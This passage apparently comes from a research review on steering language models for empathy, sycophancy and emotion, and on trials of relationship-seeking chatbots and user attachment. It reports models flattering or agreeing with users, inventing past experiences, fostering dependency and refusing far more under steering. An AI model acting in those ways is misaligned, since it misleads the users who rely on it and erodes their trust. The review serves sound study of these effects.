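### Two studies, one rubric

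Ha and colleagues used the same rubric as Jisun and two of the same models. They concluded that empathy is steerable, while Jisun concluded that detecting empathy doesn't give reliable control over it. The two studies differ in their methods and standards.

| | Ha and colleagues | Jisun |
|---|---|---|
| Where they read activations | Last token of a person's reply | After the whole exchange, just before the model would write |
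| Strongest push | 2 times the gap between high- and low-empathy examples | At least 3 times that gap |
| Prompts | 200 | 50 |
| Scoring | Classifier and GPT-5-mini | Classifier, two language models and six volunteers |
| Standard of success | The intended score moves the right way | It also moves more than the other score and more than with random directions |

On affective empathy, the results hardly conflict. Ha and colleagues raised Qwen's score by 0.235 with their strongest steering, compared with Jisun's 0.29. In Llama, their best gain was 0.08 and Jisun's was 0.11. One study calls this steerable because the scores consistently moved in the intended direction, while the other calls it partial because the gains were small next to the natural gap and people had not confirmed them. Both descriptions are fair, but the second matters more to a developer who wants a noticeably warmer chatbot.

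The results for cognitive empathy differ. At their strongest steering, Ha and colleagues raised Llama's interpretations score by 1.08, while Jisun's stayed flat. A coarse classifier doesn't explain this, since almost any instrument should detect a change that large. Steering strength and layer don't explain it either, because Jisun steered harder and also steered Llama at layer 15. The position where they read the activations is a more likely explanation. An activation from the end of a reply may capture how to write that kind of reply, while one from just before the reply begins may capture the model's representation of the exchange. This explanation is uncertain, though, because Jisun built another cognitive vector from activations recorded while the models were writing, and it had no large effect either.

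The gain that Ha and colleagues found is uncertain, since GPT-5-mini barely detected it. They acknowledge that their classifier also behaves as if it had only two levels, which may have inflated their results. Such coarse scoring could have hidden a small improvement in the other study and exaggerated one in theirs. Neither study establishes that steering made a model show more understanding.

### Predicting when steering will work

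The problem extends beyond empathy. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, found that the difference between average activations was among the best ways to detect a concept, but that prompting beat every other method at producing it. *Representation Without Control* (2026) studied how earlier outcomes affect a model's choices, and found that the relevant information could be read from the activations but not used for steering.

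Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to correct a failure in which a model usually gets a medical question right but sometimes reasons its way to a wrong answer. A probe identified these failures with 71.6% accuracy, modestly better than the 66.7% from always guessing the more common label. None of the 29 ways of steering that Liu tried helped. The steering code did work in a positive control, where it changed how often the model refused requests.

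About 88% of the failure direction overlapped with a general direction that separates right answers from wrong ones. Erasing the failure direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions didn't lower it at all. The failure direction evidently included something the model needs to answer questions, so steering along it couldn't correct the failure without also affecting that ability. An empathy vector could have the same problem if it overlaps heavily with, for example, how a model recognises an ordinary conversation.

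Several researchers have looked for warning signs that a developer could check before steering. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, compare the gap between two sets of examples with the spread within them:

signal-to-noise ratio = (length of the gap)² / (variance of one set + variance of the other)

If the averages are 3 units apart and each set has a total variance of 6, the ratio is 9/12, or 0.75. Across six models and 38 sets of multiple-choice questions, the ratio had a correlation of 0.76 with how well steering worked. The ratio is a stricter test than whether a probe can tell the sets apart, because a probe can succeed using one narrow difference while the examples vary widely in every other respect. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, also found that steering is more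 reliable when the differences between individual pairs of examples point the same way. Even then, a vector that works on average can have no effect, or the opposite effect, on some prompts.

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, predicts where steering will work by using the model's own output step instead of a trained probe. The method converts the activation at a middle layer into a prediction of the next word and checks whether the prediction is right. Across 24 concepts and five models, the accuracy of these early predictions correlated with steering success at 0.86 to 0.91. But a trained probe was over 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, including early layers where steering did nothing. Billa's method suits questions with one-word answers, such as which country Paris is the capital of. It may not work for empathy, because no single word marks a reply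 as empathetic.

Choosing the steering strength is a separate problem. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered replies from three small models, covering 150 targets such as using emojis, asking a clarifying question or replying as a caring peer. Replies missed the target when steering was too weak and became incoherent when it was too strong. Between 11% and 23% of replies succeeded, depending on the model and method. These rates are low partly because they include strengths that were bound to fail. But the strength that worked also varied a lot between targets and somewhat between prompts, so a single strength λ for every conversation will often be wrong.

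Fan and colleagues could predict the outcome fairly well from the activations behind the first few tokens of a reply. By trying the most promising steering strengths first, they achieved about 98% of the success of an exhaustive search while generating about 11% as much text. A developer could use this method to abandon a bad setting early. However, it predicts only whether the target appears in a coherent reply, and a reply can sound caring without helping the user.

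A probe that can't steer a model may still be useful for monitoring it. Liu couldn't correct the medical errors but could use a probe to flag some answers that were likely to be wrong. Cadile similarly proposes using probes to monitor empathy while a model is running, which takes little compute. The probes would first need testing on ordinary conversations, since two of the three failed on just 12 new texts.

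## Emotion vectors and the trade between flattery and harshness

Most of the vectors described so far came from texts that differed in how empathic they were. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic started from emotions instead. They found vectors for 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported that these vectors influence how sycophantic the model is. Suppressing positive emotions made Claude less sycophantic but harsher. If that trade were unavoidable, a chatbot could comfort the graduate only by also taking her side. Experiments on other models suggest that much of the trade comes from steering with vectors that change several things at once.

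### From stories to emotion vectors

The researchers listed 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and had Claude write one-paragraph stories in which a character feels each one. Claude wrote 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics, for a total of 1,200 per emotion. The researchers ran the stories through the model and averaged its activations from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Each emotion's vector is the average for its stories minus the average across all emotions, so like the empathy vectors, it is a difference between two averages. Since the stories for every emotion cover the same topics, differences in subject should mostly cancel out.

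The vectors still responded to some things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the researchers ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model and found the directions in which its activations varied most, known as principal components. They took enough of these to account for half the variation and removed them from every emotion vector. The main findings held with or without this step.

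Neutral text can't reveal every unwanted component of an emotion vector. For instance, if loving characters in the stories rarely tell others they are wrong, the loving vector may include a reluctance to disagree.

The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. In one test, a user mentioned taking Tylenol and asked for advice. When the researchers raised the stated dose to a dangerous level and left the rest of the message almost unchanged, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector became less active.

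### When the "loving" vector is active

The loving vector is active in many conversations that have nothing to do with love. The researchers wrote twelve messages that each implied a different emotion, such as one from a user whose dog had died that morning and one from a user facing eviction. All twelve activated the loving vector just before Claude's reply. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the research, also reports that when a user says everything is terrible, the vector becomes active before the empathetic reply and stays active during it.

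This could have reflected the user's own emotion, so the researchers also tried eight messages that called for a reply in a different emotional tone from the user's. In all eight, the loving vector was more active at the start of Claude's turn than at the end of the user's. The emotion vectors' activity during the reply also correlated more strongly with their activity at the start of Claude's turn (0.87) than with their activity at the end of the user's message (0.59).

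Some of those replies disagreed with the user. One user had been having sharp chest pains for weeks and was sure they were nothing. Claude thanked them for sharing this, then said it needed to be direct about getting proper care. Another user had put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency, and Claude's reply began, "I'm concerned about this decision." So in ordinary use, the loving vector can be active while Claude tells someone they are making a mistake.

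Artificially adding more of the loving vector could have a different effect. Sofroniew and colleagues calculated that this vector raises the probability of words such as "loved" and "treasure", and that the words whose probability it lowers most include "supposedly", "presumably" and "allegedly". Adding a lot of it might therefore remove some scepticism as well as add affection, although a list of words is weak evidence for that.

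The researchers use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that resemble those of a person influenced by an emotion and arise from a model's internal representations of emotion concepts. The term leaves open whether Claude experiences anything. The researchers also found no lasting mood. When Claude writes a story, the vectors temporarily follow the character's emotions.

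### Less flattery, more harshness

When the researchers steered Claude with positive emotion vectors such as "loving", "happy" and "calm", it became more sycophantic. Suppressing positive emotions made it less sycophantic but harsher. A model steered too far toward these emotions might tell the graduate that her sister never deserved her, while one steered too far away from them might tell her that it was only a ceremony and she should get over it.

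The geometry of the vectors may partly explain the trade. The vectors differ most along a direction that runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism, which accounts for 26% of their variation. An emotion's position along this direction correlates at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotion is. Vectors for pleasant and unpleasant emotions tend to point in opposing directions, so subtracting a pleasant emotion also moves the model towards unpleasant ones, including anger and hostility. This could make the model harsher even if kindness and disagreement were perfectly compatible.

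Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, found an axis similar to Claude's in two small open models, with correlations as high as 0.76 in Apertus-8B and 0.83 in Gemma-4-E4B. They did not steer either model, so their result doesn't show whether the trade between flattery and harshness appears there too.

### The same test in two open models

A replication in Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 3 27B included steering. The researchers built each emotion vector in much the same way, from 600 stories, and averaged "happy", "loving" and "proud" into one positive direction. They then gave the models 100 prompts containing false or doubtful claims, including delusions, bad business ideas and pseudoscience. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled each reply for whether it went along with the claim and whether its tone was warm, neutral or harsh.

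Without steering, Qwen was sycophantic in about 20% of replies and Gemma in about 17%. Adding the positive direction made both models warmer and more sycophantic. Subtracting it made Qwen much less sycophantic but harsher, while Gemma wasn't harsh at any setting. The Gemma result is some evidence against a universal trade between flattery and harshness, but it isn't strong, because the researchers kept Gemma's λ between −0.2 and 0.2 to avoid unstable output, while Qwen's ranged from −0.5 to 0.5.

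The researchers suspected that the sycophancy really came from approval-seeking mixed in with the positive emotions. To test this, they made another direction from "approval-seeking", "validation-seeking" and "people-pleasing". Adding it raised sycophancy to about 80% in Qwen and 62% in Gemma. They then removed whatever this direction had in common with positive emotion.

With the trimmed direction, Qwen's sycophancy was about 18% instead of 80%, and its replies stayed warm. Gemma's sycophancy fell too. The positive direction still increased sycophancy after the researchers removed its approval-seeking part. They concluded that approval-seeking doesn't drive sycophancy, and that the trimmed direction might reduce sycophancy without making a model harsh.

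Both conclusions are slightly too strong. Once everything pleasant has been removed from the people-pleasing direction, it's hard to say what the direction represents, and it may no longer be approval-seeking at all. In Qwen, the drop from about 20% to 18% amounts to two replies in 100. It is safer to conclude that a model can stay warm when steered in a way that doesn't make it more sycophantic. Even that depends on a single judge that labelled both tone and agreement, and a reply's friendly tone may have affected how the judge labelled its agreement.

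### Does a more pleasant model always agree more?

If flattery and harshness were two ends of one scale, making a model more pleasant should always make it more sycophantic. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, tested something close to this prediction. They made separate directions for an emotion's pleasantness and intensity, then steered Llama-3.1-8B while it answered multiple-choice questions from users who had stated an opinion. The table shows how often the model chose the user's side on two of the question sets, with λ = ±0.30.

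| Steering | Political questions (%) | Survey on language technology (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78 | 97 |
| Less pleasant | 47 | 91 |
| More pleasant | – | 85 |
| Less intense | 61 | 84 |
| More intense | 84 | – |

On the survey, making the model more pleasant reduced sycophancy more than making it less pleasant did. The model already agreed with users 97% of the time, so almost any disturbance would have lowered that rate. Still, intensity had a more consistent effect than pleasantness, which would be unexpected if harshness and flattery were two ends of a single scale.

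Calming a model also has side effects. Lowering intensity with λ = −0.45 raised the refusal rate on a test of over-cautiousness from 20% to 86%. Much of the output at that strength was abnormal, so a milder setting would probably do less damage.

Personas give similarly mixed results. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) compared agreeable and disagreeable personas in 13 open models. Agreeable personas made some models, such as Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, clearly more sycophantic, but other models showed no link or the opposite one. Pulipaka and colleagues' prompt, which asked for firmness about facts and attention to feelings, had also reduced sycophancy without making GPT-6 Astra or Gemini colder. The link between kindness and agreement is common, but it varies too much between models to look like a general rule.

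### Vectors that lump behaviours together

A steering vector can look precise because nobody has tested what else it changes. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) made a vector from the difference between Llama-3-8B's activations when it disagreed with a user and when it agreed. He then had users take both sides of each question in separate conversations. If a model agrees both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats, it is probably just agreeing with whoever is speaking.

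Without steering, the model agreed with these interchangeable opinions and with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, more than 90% of the time. At a λ of 2, agreement fell to 9% for the opinions and 72% for the true statements. The vector mostly reduced sycophancy, but it also made the model less likely to confirm facts, which a test with only false claims would not have shown.

The prompt mattered more than the vector. Buchan had told the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation. With a neutral prompt and no steering, the model agreed with the interchangeable opinions only 5% of the time and confirmed the true statements every time.

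Finer labels can produce a more selective vector. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) made separate vectors for agreeing with false claims, agreeing with true claims and praising the user. They mostly used arithmetic and simple facts, and kept only questions the model could answer correctly without pressure from the user. In Qwen3-30B, the vectors for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical in the early layers (cosine about 0.99) but nearly perpendicular by layer 25 (cosine about 0.07).

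This table shows how many percentage points each vector changed its target behaviour, averaged over layers, and the largest change it caused in either of the other two behaviours.

| Model | Vector | Target behaviour | Largest other change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Agreeing with false claims | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Agreeing with false claims | 7.1 | 0.6 |
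| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Buchan's steering was imprecise probably more because of his labels than because of the layer he chose. His vector came from all agreement, true or false, and it reduced both. The two kinds might still have been mixed at layer 8, where he steered, but he found the same lack of precision at layer 16.

Emotion vectors are even less precise for this purpose because nobody labelled the stories for agreement, so the harshness in Claude is weak evidence that kindness requires flattery. But Vennemeyer and colleagues haven't shown that kindness and flattery can be separated. They did not test emotional validation, and their main tests had correct answers, whereas a model can't look up whether the graduate's sister ever cared.

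*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) searched two small models for a linear direction that governs giving in when a user pushes back, and found no usable one.

### Persona vectors

Anthropic's earlier persona vectors target traits directly. An automated process generates contrasting replies from a description of a trait, then computes the vector from those replies in the usual way. The Decoder reported that the method worked on Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and that adding the sycophancy vector produced excessive flattery. Politeness has a separate vector, so a developer could in principle try to increase politeness while reducing sycophancy.

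In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) tested vectors that were not designed to affect sycophancy. Each came from a model playing a role, such as a skeptic, a judge or a devil's advocate. On philosophical questions, the vectors from these three roles reduced sycophancy on average 68% as much as a purpose-built sycophancy vector in Gemma 2 27B, and 98% as much in Qwen 3 32B. The Qwen result is less impressive because random vectors of the same strength also reduced sycophancy in that model.

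The skeptic and judge vectors didn't make Qwen disagree with facts. In a small test, it still gave the right answer to all 16 true and false claims. Roles such as peacekeeper didn't reliably make either model more sycophantic, which is more evidence that a model can have a gentle manner without agreeing with the user.

Kelkar and colleagues did not measure warmth. Under the skeptic vector, Gemma told a user with a philosophical theory "I must respectfully disagree", and Qwen used the same phrase with a user who thought water was an element. The phrase is polite, but it would be a poor way to start a reply to someone crying about her sister.

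### The missing examples

Ogasawara and colleagues tried to separate warmth from sycophancy but recovered only part of the lost warmth. Their choice of examples may be the reason. When they plotted the examples by position on the two vectors, almost none fell in the region for text that was warm but not sycophantic, and correcting the angle between the vectors can't make up for that shortage. They believe that some examples showed both traits despite being designed to capture only one.

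One of their sample conversations does show the combination they wanted. A user was feeling down and hoped ice cream would help. The model, steered towards warmth and away from sycophancy, was understanding about the mood but weighed the drawbacks and suggested healthier options. A fairer test of whether the trade is avoidable would use a vector built from many pairs of replies, one like that and one equally warm that simply agrees. For the graduate, both replies could begin with the same sentence about how much the empty seat must have hurt, and differ only in whether the next sentence accepts that her sister has never cared.

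## A four-week trial of steered models with human users

The steering experiments so far scored a model's text or asked people to read it. Between April and June 2025, researchers in Britain had people talk to a steered model, some every weekday for four weeks. People who got the friendlier versions felt better understood and were sadder when the conversations ended. But they did not reliably find the model more helpful, and after a month their mental health and social lives were about the same as those of people who got the colder versions.

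### A vector trained on pairs of replies

Most of the vectors described so far are differences between two averages. The British researchers instead trained their vector, adjusting its numbers until adding it to the activations changed the model's replies the way they wanted.

Three language models wrote 5,510 test cases, in which a user might ask for a fact or emotional support. Each case had one reply that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. Another model rated the cases for coherence, relevance and realism, and the researchers kept the 89% that scored above 7 out of 10. They then branched the longer conversations at each of the assistant's turns, which gave them 16,141 examples, and held back 245 of these for testing.

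For each example, the training method (bidirectional preference optimization) picks d = +1 or d = −1 at random and adds dv to the activations h at one layer. It then works out how much more or less likely each reply has become:

change(reply) = log p(reply | h + dv) − log p(reply | h)

loss = −log σ(0.1 × d × [change(seeking reply) − change(avoiding reply)])

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. A vector that has no effect on the replies has a loss of log 2, or about 0.693. If adding v makes the seeking reply four times as likely and the avoiding reply half as likely, the difference in the square brackets is log 4 − log 0.5, or about 2.08, and the loss falls to about 0.595. When d = −1, the method subtracts the vector and rewards the opposite result, so training produces a single vector that works in both directions.

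This procedure favors vectors that change what the model writes, so it is less likely than averaging to produce a vector that detects a quality but can't control it, as some of Jisun's vectors did.

The researchers trained 32 vectors on two sizes of Llama-3.1 and chose one for layer 31 of the 70-billion-parameter model, because it changed the replies a lot without making them much less coherent. They set λ to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 to make five versions of the model, from the most relationship-avoiding to the most relationship-seeking.

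This vector worked better than prompts, unlike the vectors in Ha and colleagues' experiments. Each unit of λ raised an LLM judge's score for relationship-seeking by 2.39 points on a ten-point scale. Prompts describing equivalent levels raised it by 1.83 points in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.78 in GPT-4o. The vector was also harder for users to override. When a simulated user said something like "talk to me like we're close friends" partway through a conversation, the steered model's score moved by less than 0.25 points at λ = ±1.5, while the prompted models' scores moved by about 4. The unsteered Llama was just as easy to shift, so the main analysis leaves out λ = 0 and compares the two positive values of λ with the two negative ones.

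### Relationship-seeking is broader than empathy

The vector controls how much the model behaves as though it wants a relationship with the user. This behavior includes acknowledging the user's feelings, simulating emotions of its own, disclosing things about itself and claiming past experiences. If the graduate wrote to a strongly relationship-seeking version about her sister, it might say that her message made it sad, which overlaps with expressed empathy, and that it remembers being let down too, which is made up.

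Participants judged relationship-seeking on six scales: how sociable, sensitive, warm, personal, human-like and friend-like the model was. Only sensitivity and warmth come close to what most people mean by empathy. The vector's effects may therefore not be due to empathy, and a model could be very empathic at λ = 0 or below.

The vector also made the model more sycophantic, steadily raising its score on a sycophancy test from 36.9% at λ = −1.5 to 88.6% at λ = 1.5. The trials used a narrower range of λ, but the friendlier versions would still have agreed with users more often. Some participants may have felt understood because the model agreed with them, and the trials can't separate feeling understood from being agreed with. Scores on most of the other 11 tests, which covered knowledge, reasoning, coding and safety, stayed within 2% to 5% of the unsteered model's for λ between −1 and 1.

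### Checking the dose

Before the main trials, 297 people helped check that the vector worked as intended. They rated ready-made conversations and then chatted with the model with the vector applied at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They also ranked sets of four replies from most to least relationship-seeking, and talked to four versions of the model at once.

Their ratings of relationship-seeking rose roughly linearly with λ, and the text remained coherent between −1 and 1, so the researchers used that range. If people had barely noticed a difference between λ = 0.5 and λ = 1, a levelling-off in their attachment might only mean that the vector had little further effect on the model's behaviour. Because they did notice a difference, any dip in attachment at λ = 1 more likely reflects how people respond to a very friendly machine.

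### Who talked to the model, and about what

The longer trial enrolled 2,028 UK adults, recruited online to resemble the population in age, gender and race. Of these, 1,996 had at least one conversation with the model and 1,820 reached the final session. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes each weekday. A second trial gave 1,506 people a single session and surveyed them again about a month later.

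The researchers randomly varied three things in both trials:

- Steering strength, with about 400 people at each of the five values of λ in the longer trial.
- Subject. Half of the participants discussed their emotional and personal well-being, choosing from 25 topics such as health, careers and relationships. The others debated UK policy with the model, which always argued in favour of the proposal.
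- Memory. Half had a model that received summaries of their earlier conversations, along with an instruction to use them. For the others, every conversation started afresh.

After each conversation, participants rated how likeable, engaging and helpful the model was, from 0 to 100. Every Friday, they also rated their attachment to it. The researchers randomly assigned participants to λ, subject and memory conditions, but not to the longer or shorter trial, so comparisons between the two trials are weaker evidence.

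### Liking less and wanting more

At first, the relationship-seeking versions scored 11 points higher for engagement than the relationship-avoiding ones. Over the month, that advantage shrank to 4 points, partly because people came to like the less friendly versions more. Relationship-seeking did not reliably increase helpfulness.

Its effects on how people related to the model were clearer. The table shows the difference between the seeking and avoiding versions on scales from 0 to 100.

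| Outcome | Difference in points |
|---|---|
| Feeling understood by the AI | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Impression that AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Belief that AI really is conscious | +4.9 |

The measure of feeling understood combines three statements: that the participant felt connected to the AI, that it was aware of what they were thinking or feeling, and that it really understood them. This is close to perceived empathy, and a gain of 10 points is one of the larger effects in the trial. But a friendly manner evidently gave some people the impression of being known, whether or not the model had any information about them. Among participants whose model had no memory of earlier conversations, those with a relationship-seeking version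 rated it 13.2 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 100, for seeming to remember them. Real memory had little effect on most outcomes, although people noticed it easily.

The researchers explain the changes over the month with a distinction from addiction research between "liking", which is how pleasant something is, and "wanting", which is the urge to have more of it. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes that no longer give much pleasure. In the trial, the friendlier versions gradually lost their appeal and people came to feel less understood, but their sadness at parting grew.

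To see how many individuals followed this pattern, the researchers estimated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell.

| Liking | Wanting | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Rose | 45.2% |
| Fell | Fell | 18.1% |
| Rose | Fell | 13.8% |
| Fell | Rose | 23.0% |

The last group shows what the researchers call signals of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of an avoiding one, one more would join this group. That is a difference of about 4 percentage points, so most people in the group would probably have been there with either model. The estimate was one more for every 11 people when the researchers compared a relationship-seeking model discussing emotional subjects, the combination most like an AI companion, with an avoiding model discussing political subjects.

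"Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. The classification uses only the direction of each trend, so someone whose liking fell by a point while their sadness rose by a point would count as dependent. Nobody assessed whether these participants had trouble stopping.

### Moderate friendliness had the strongest effect

Engagement, attachment, seeing the AI as a friend and wanting AI companionship in future all peaked at λ = 0.5. At λ = 1, people liked the model less and became less attached to it. The researchers compare this with the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look nearly human. A chatbot that claims to have had a childhood or displays a lot of emotion may put people off in a similar way.

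So the strongest version isn't necessarily the most likely to create attachment. A developer who removed only the most extravagant claims might even bring a model closer to the strength at which attachment peaks. The researchers had GPT-4.1 score replies from 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and found that relationship-seeking was rising by 0.95 points a year on the ten-point scale. Models current at the time averaged about the level of λ = 0.3. The trial tested only five strengths, so the true peak could be somewhat above or below 0.5, but these models were not far from it.

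Developers often train models on preferences that people express after a single conversation, when a relationship-seeking model is at its most appealing. In this trial, the friendlier versions still led on engagement after a month, but ratings from the first session overstated that lead nearly threefold and could not show how attachment developed. A single session had no detectable effect on people's intention to seek AI companionship a month later, but four weeks of conversations did have an effect. Rewards based on a simulated user's mood also miss these later effects, because they don't measure anything after the conversation ends.

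### Better moods, but no better month

People's moods were about 2.5 points more positive right after a conversation with a relationship-seeking model than after one with a relationship-avoiding model. This benefit shrank over the following weeks.

Before and after the month, participants also answered established questionnaires about depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social contact. The researchers combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. The difference between the seeking and avoiding versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health, with a margin of error of 0.05, and 0.04 for social health, with a margin of 0.06. Because these margins are narrow, a month of friendlier replies is unlikely to have had more than a very small average effect in either direction.

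The subject of conversation mattered slightly more. People who talked about their own emotions ended the month with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations below that of people who debated policy. Compared with people who had only a single session, the policy group was better off and the emotion group was no worse off, so the gap doesn't show that talking about feelings did harm. The reported improvement in the policy group is 0.09 standard deviations, but its margin of error runs from 0.08 to 0.25, which would fit an estimate nearer 0.17, so one of these figures is probably a misprint. It is also unclear why debating policy with a chatbot would improve emotional health. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the single-session and four-week trials, so the groups may have differed from the start.

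### What sadness at parting can show

The trial measured separation distress by agreement with a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." People may agree because they are attached to the model or because they enjoyed a pleasant, paid routine. At the end, 93.2% said they had enjoyed the study. Because participants were randomly assigned, general enjoyment of the study can't easily explain the 6-point difference between versions, but that difference might still reflect more enjoyable conversations rather than a bond. An average difference of 6 points could also mean that everyone was a little sadder or that a few people were much sadder.

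The researchers therefore added a test of behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would be shut down, and let them either say goodbye to their AI or leave at once. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Even so, 44% chose to say goodbye, and they had rated their sadness much higher than those who left (65.6 compared with 35.9).

This supports the questionnaire results to some extent, because sadder people acted on their sadness. It gives less support to the claim that relationship-seeking caused the attachment. Goodbyes were most common with a moderately relationship-seeking model, but also common at λ = −1, and the average difference between seeking and avoiding versions was not statistically significant. Among people who said goodbye at λ = −1, 15.8% felt more negative towards the AI afterwards, compared with at most 3.5% at other strengths.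 Perhaps this version, the coldest, replied coldly to their farewell. Politeness may also explain many of the goodbyes, though people were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after one session.

Psychologists disagree about whether feelings like these amount to attachment. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which concluded that bonds with robots and chatbots can be personally meaningful, but that the evidence doesn't show true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. Attachment might not be bad in any case. The business scholar Julian De Freitas says in *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) that it can give people a sense of security, and that the risk is that it leaves them vulnerable to what the company behind the chatbot does.

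De Freitas and his colleagues studied that risk using 54,861 Reddit posts from before and after two major updates. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% after the companion app Replika removed erotic role-play, and from 20% to 33% after OpenAI introduced GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less sycophantic than its predecessor. Some users wrote that their chatbot was "gone". People who post in such forums are probably more attached to their chatbots than most users, but their reactions show a downside that the trial could measure only indirectly. A company that makes a model friendlier may later find it hard to correct the model's faults without upsetting the people who rely on it.

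The trial had other limits. The researchers chose when people talked to the model and for how long, so nobody could turn to it late at night after an argument or talk for hours. People who look for a companion may respond differently from a cross-section of adults who are paid to chat. Llama-3.1-70B was also already much less capable than the leading models in 2025.

### Protecting the participants

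The researchers were trying to make some people more attached to a chatbot, so they needed safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute and the Oxford Internet Institute each reviewed the plans. Participants gave informed consent, and a "Report Harm" button in every conversation let them end the session and alert the researchers. Participants pressed it only for technical problems. Each week they received educational material related to their subject, and at the end the researchers explained the purpose of the study and provided resources on relationships between people and AI.

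The unused button suggests that the conversations caused little acute distress. The button would be much less useful for detecting growing attachment, because a person who looks forward to the next chat has no reason to report harm. The final explanation was probably more important for people who were growing attached, especially those who had come to think of the model as a friend or had become more inclined to believe that AI is conscious.

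### The OpenAI and MIT trial

The MIT Media Lab and OpenAI had already run a four-week trial with ChatGPT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. With a personal prompt, a user might ask for help reflecting on what they are grateful for, while with a non-personal one they might ask about the effect of remote work on productivity.

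| | Steered-model trial | OpenAI and MIT trial |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3.1-70B | ChatGPT |
| What researchers varied | Relationship-seeking, subject, memory | Text or voice, subject |
| Amount of use | Short session every weekday | Partly up to the participant |
| Main outcomes | Liking, attachment, mental and social health | Loneliness, socializing, dependence, problematic use |
| Effect of the model's manner on well-being | None detected | None detected for voice |

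OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written with the MIT team, initially reported that personal conversations were associated with more loneliness but less dependence at moderate levels of use, and that brief use of voice was associated with better well-being. But in the revised paper, Fang and colleagues report no significant effect of any assigned condition on any of the four outcomes. The early findings are therefore a weak basis for designing a chatbot.

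People who chose to use ChatGPT more did tend to have worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. Heavy use may have caused this, but lonely people may also have turned to the chatbot more. The steered-model trial avoids that ambiguity by fixing the amount of use, but this also means it can't show what happens when people choose to use a friendly model for hours.

In both trials, the design of the chatbot made little difference to well-being over a month. Their results on attachment are also compatible. The earlier trial tested a more engaging voice, which is a much smaller change than making a model behave as though it wants a relationship. It also had only about 330 people in each voice condition, while the British trial had about 800 on each side of its main comparison.

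Neither trial randomly assigned people to go without AI, so neither can show whether talking to a chatbot is better than not talking to one. In a smaller trial, reported in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) found that 21 days with a companion chatbot had no significant effect on people's social health and relationships. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial's 183 participants either chatted daily or played word games, and four weeks later the word games had proved more habit-forming. With so few people, the trial could easily have missed effects as small as those the larger trials looked for.

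Longer use may be worse for people who seek out AI companions. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, and surveyed them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because users spent less time with other people. But only 439 of them answered the second survey, though the analysis adjusted for this. The study was also observational, so people whose lives were getting worse may have relied on the app more.

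Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, did compare using AI with going without. They asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness by about 0.10 standard deviations, and the difference remained two weeks after people started using AI again. The effect was small, and participants knew which group they were in, which may have influenced their answers. It probably also had little to do with a model's warmth, because 84.4% of participants used AI mostly for productivity. During the break, participants asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to a chatbot.

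## Testing whether an empathic model manipulates

People in the British trial grew more attached to the friendlier versions of the model, but their attachment doesn't show that those versions manipulated them. Someone can become attached to a chatbot that is honest and never presses them to stay. A chatbot can also use manipulative tactics that don't work. A test for manipulation therefore has to cover both what a model does and how people respond.

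### Manipulation and rational persuasion

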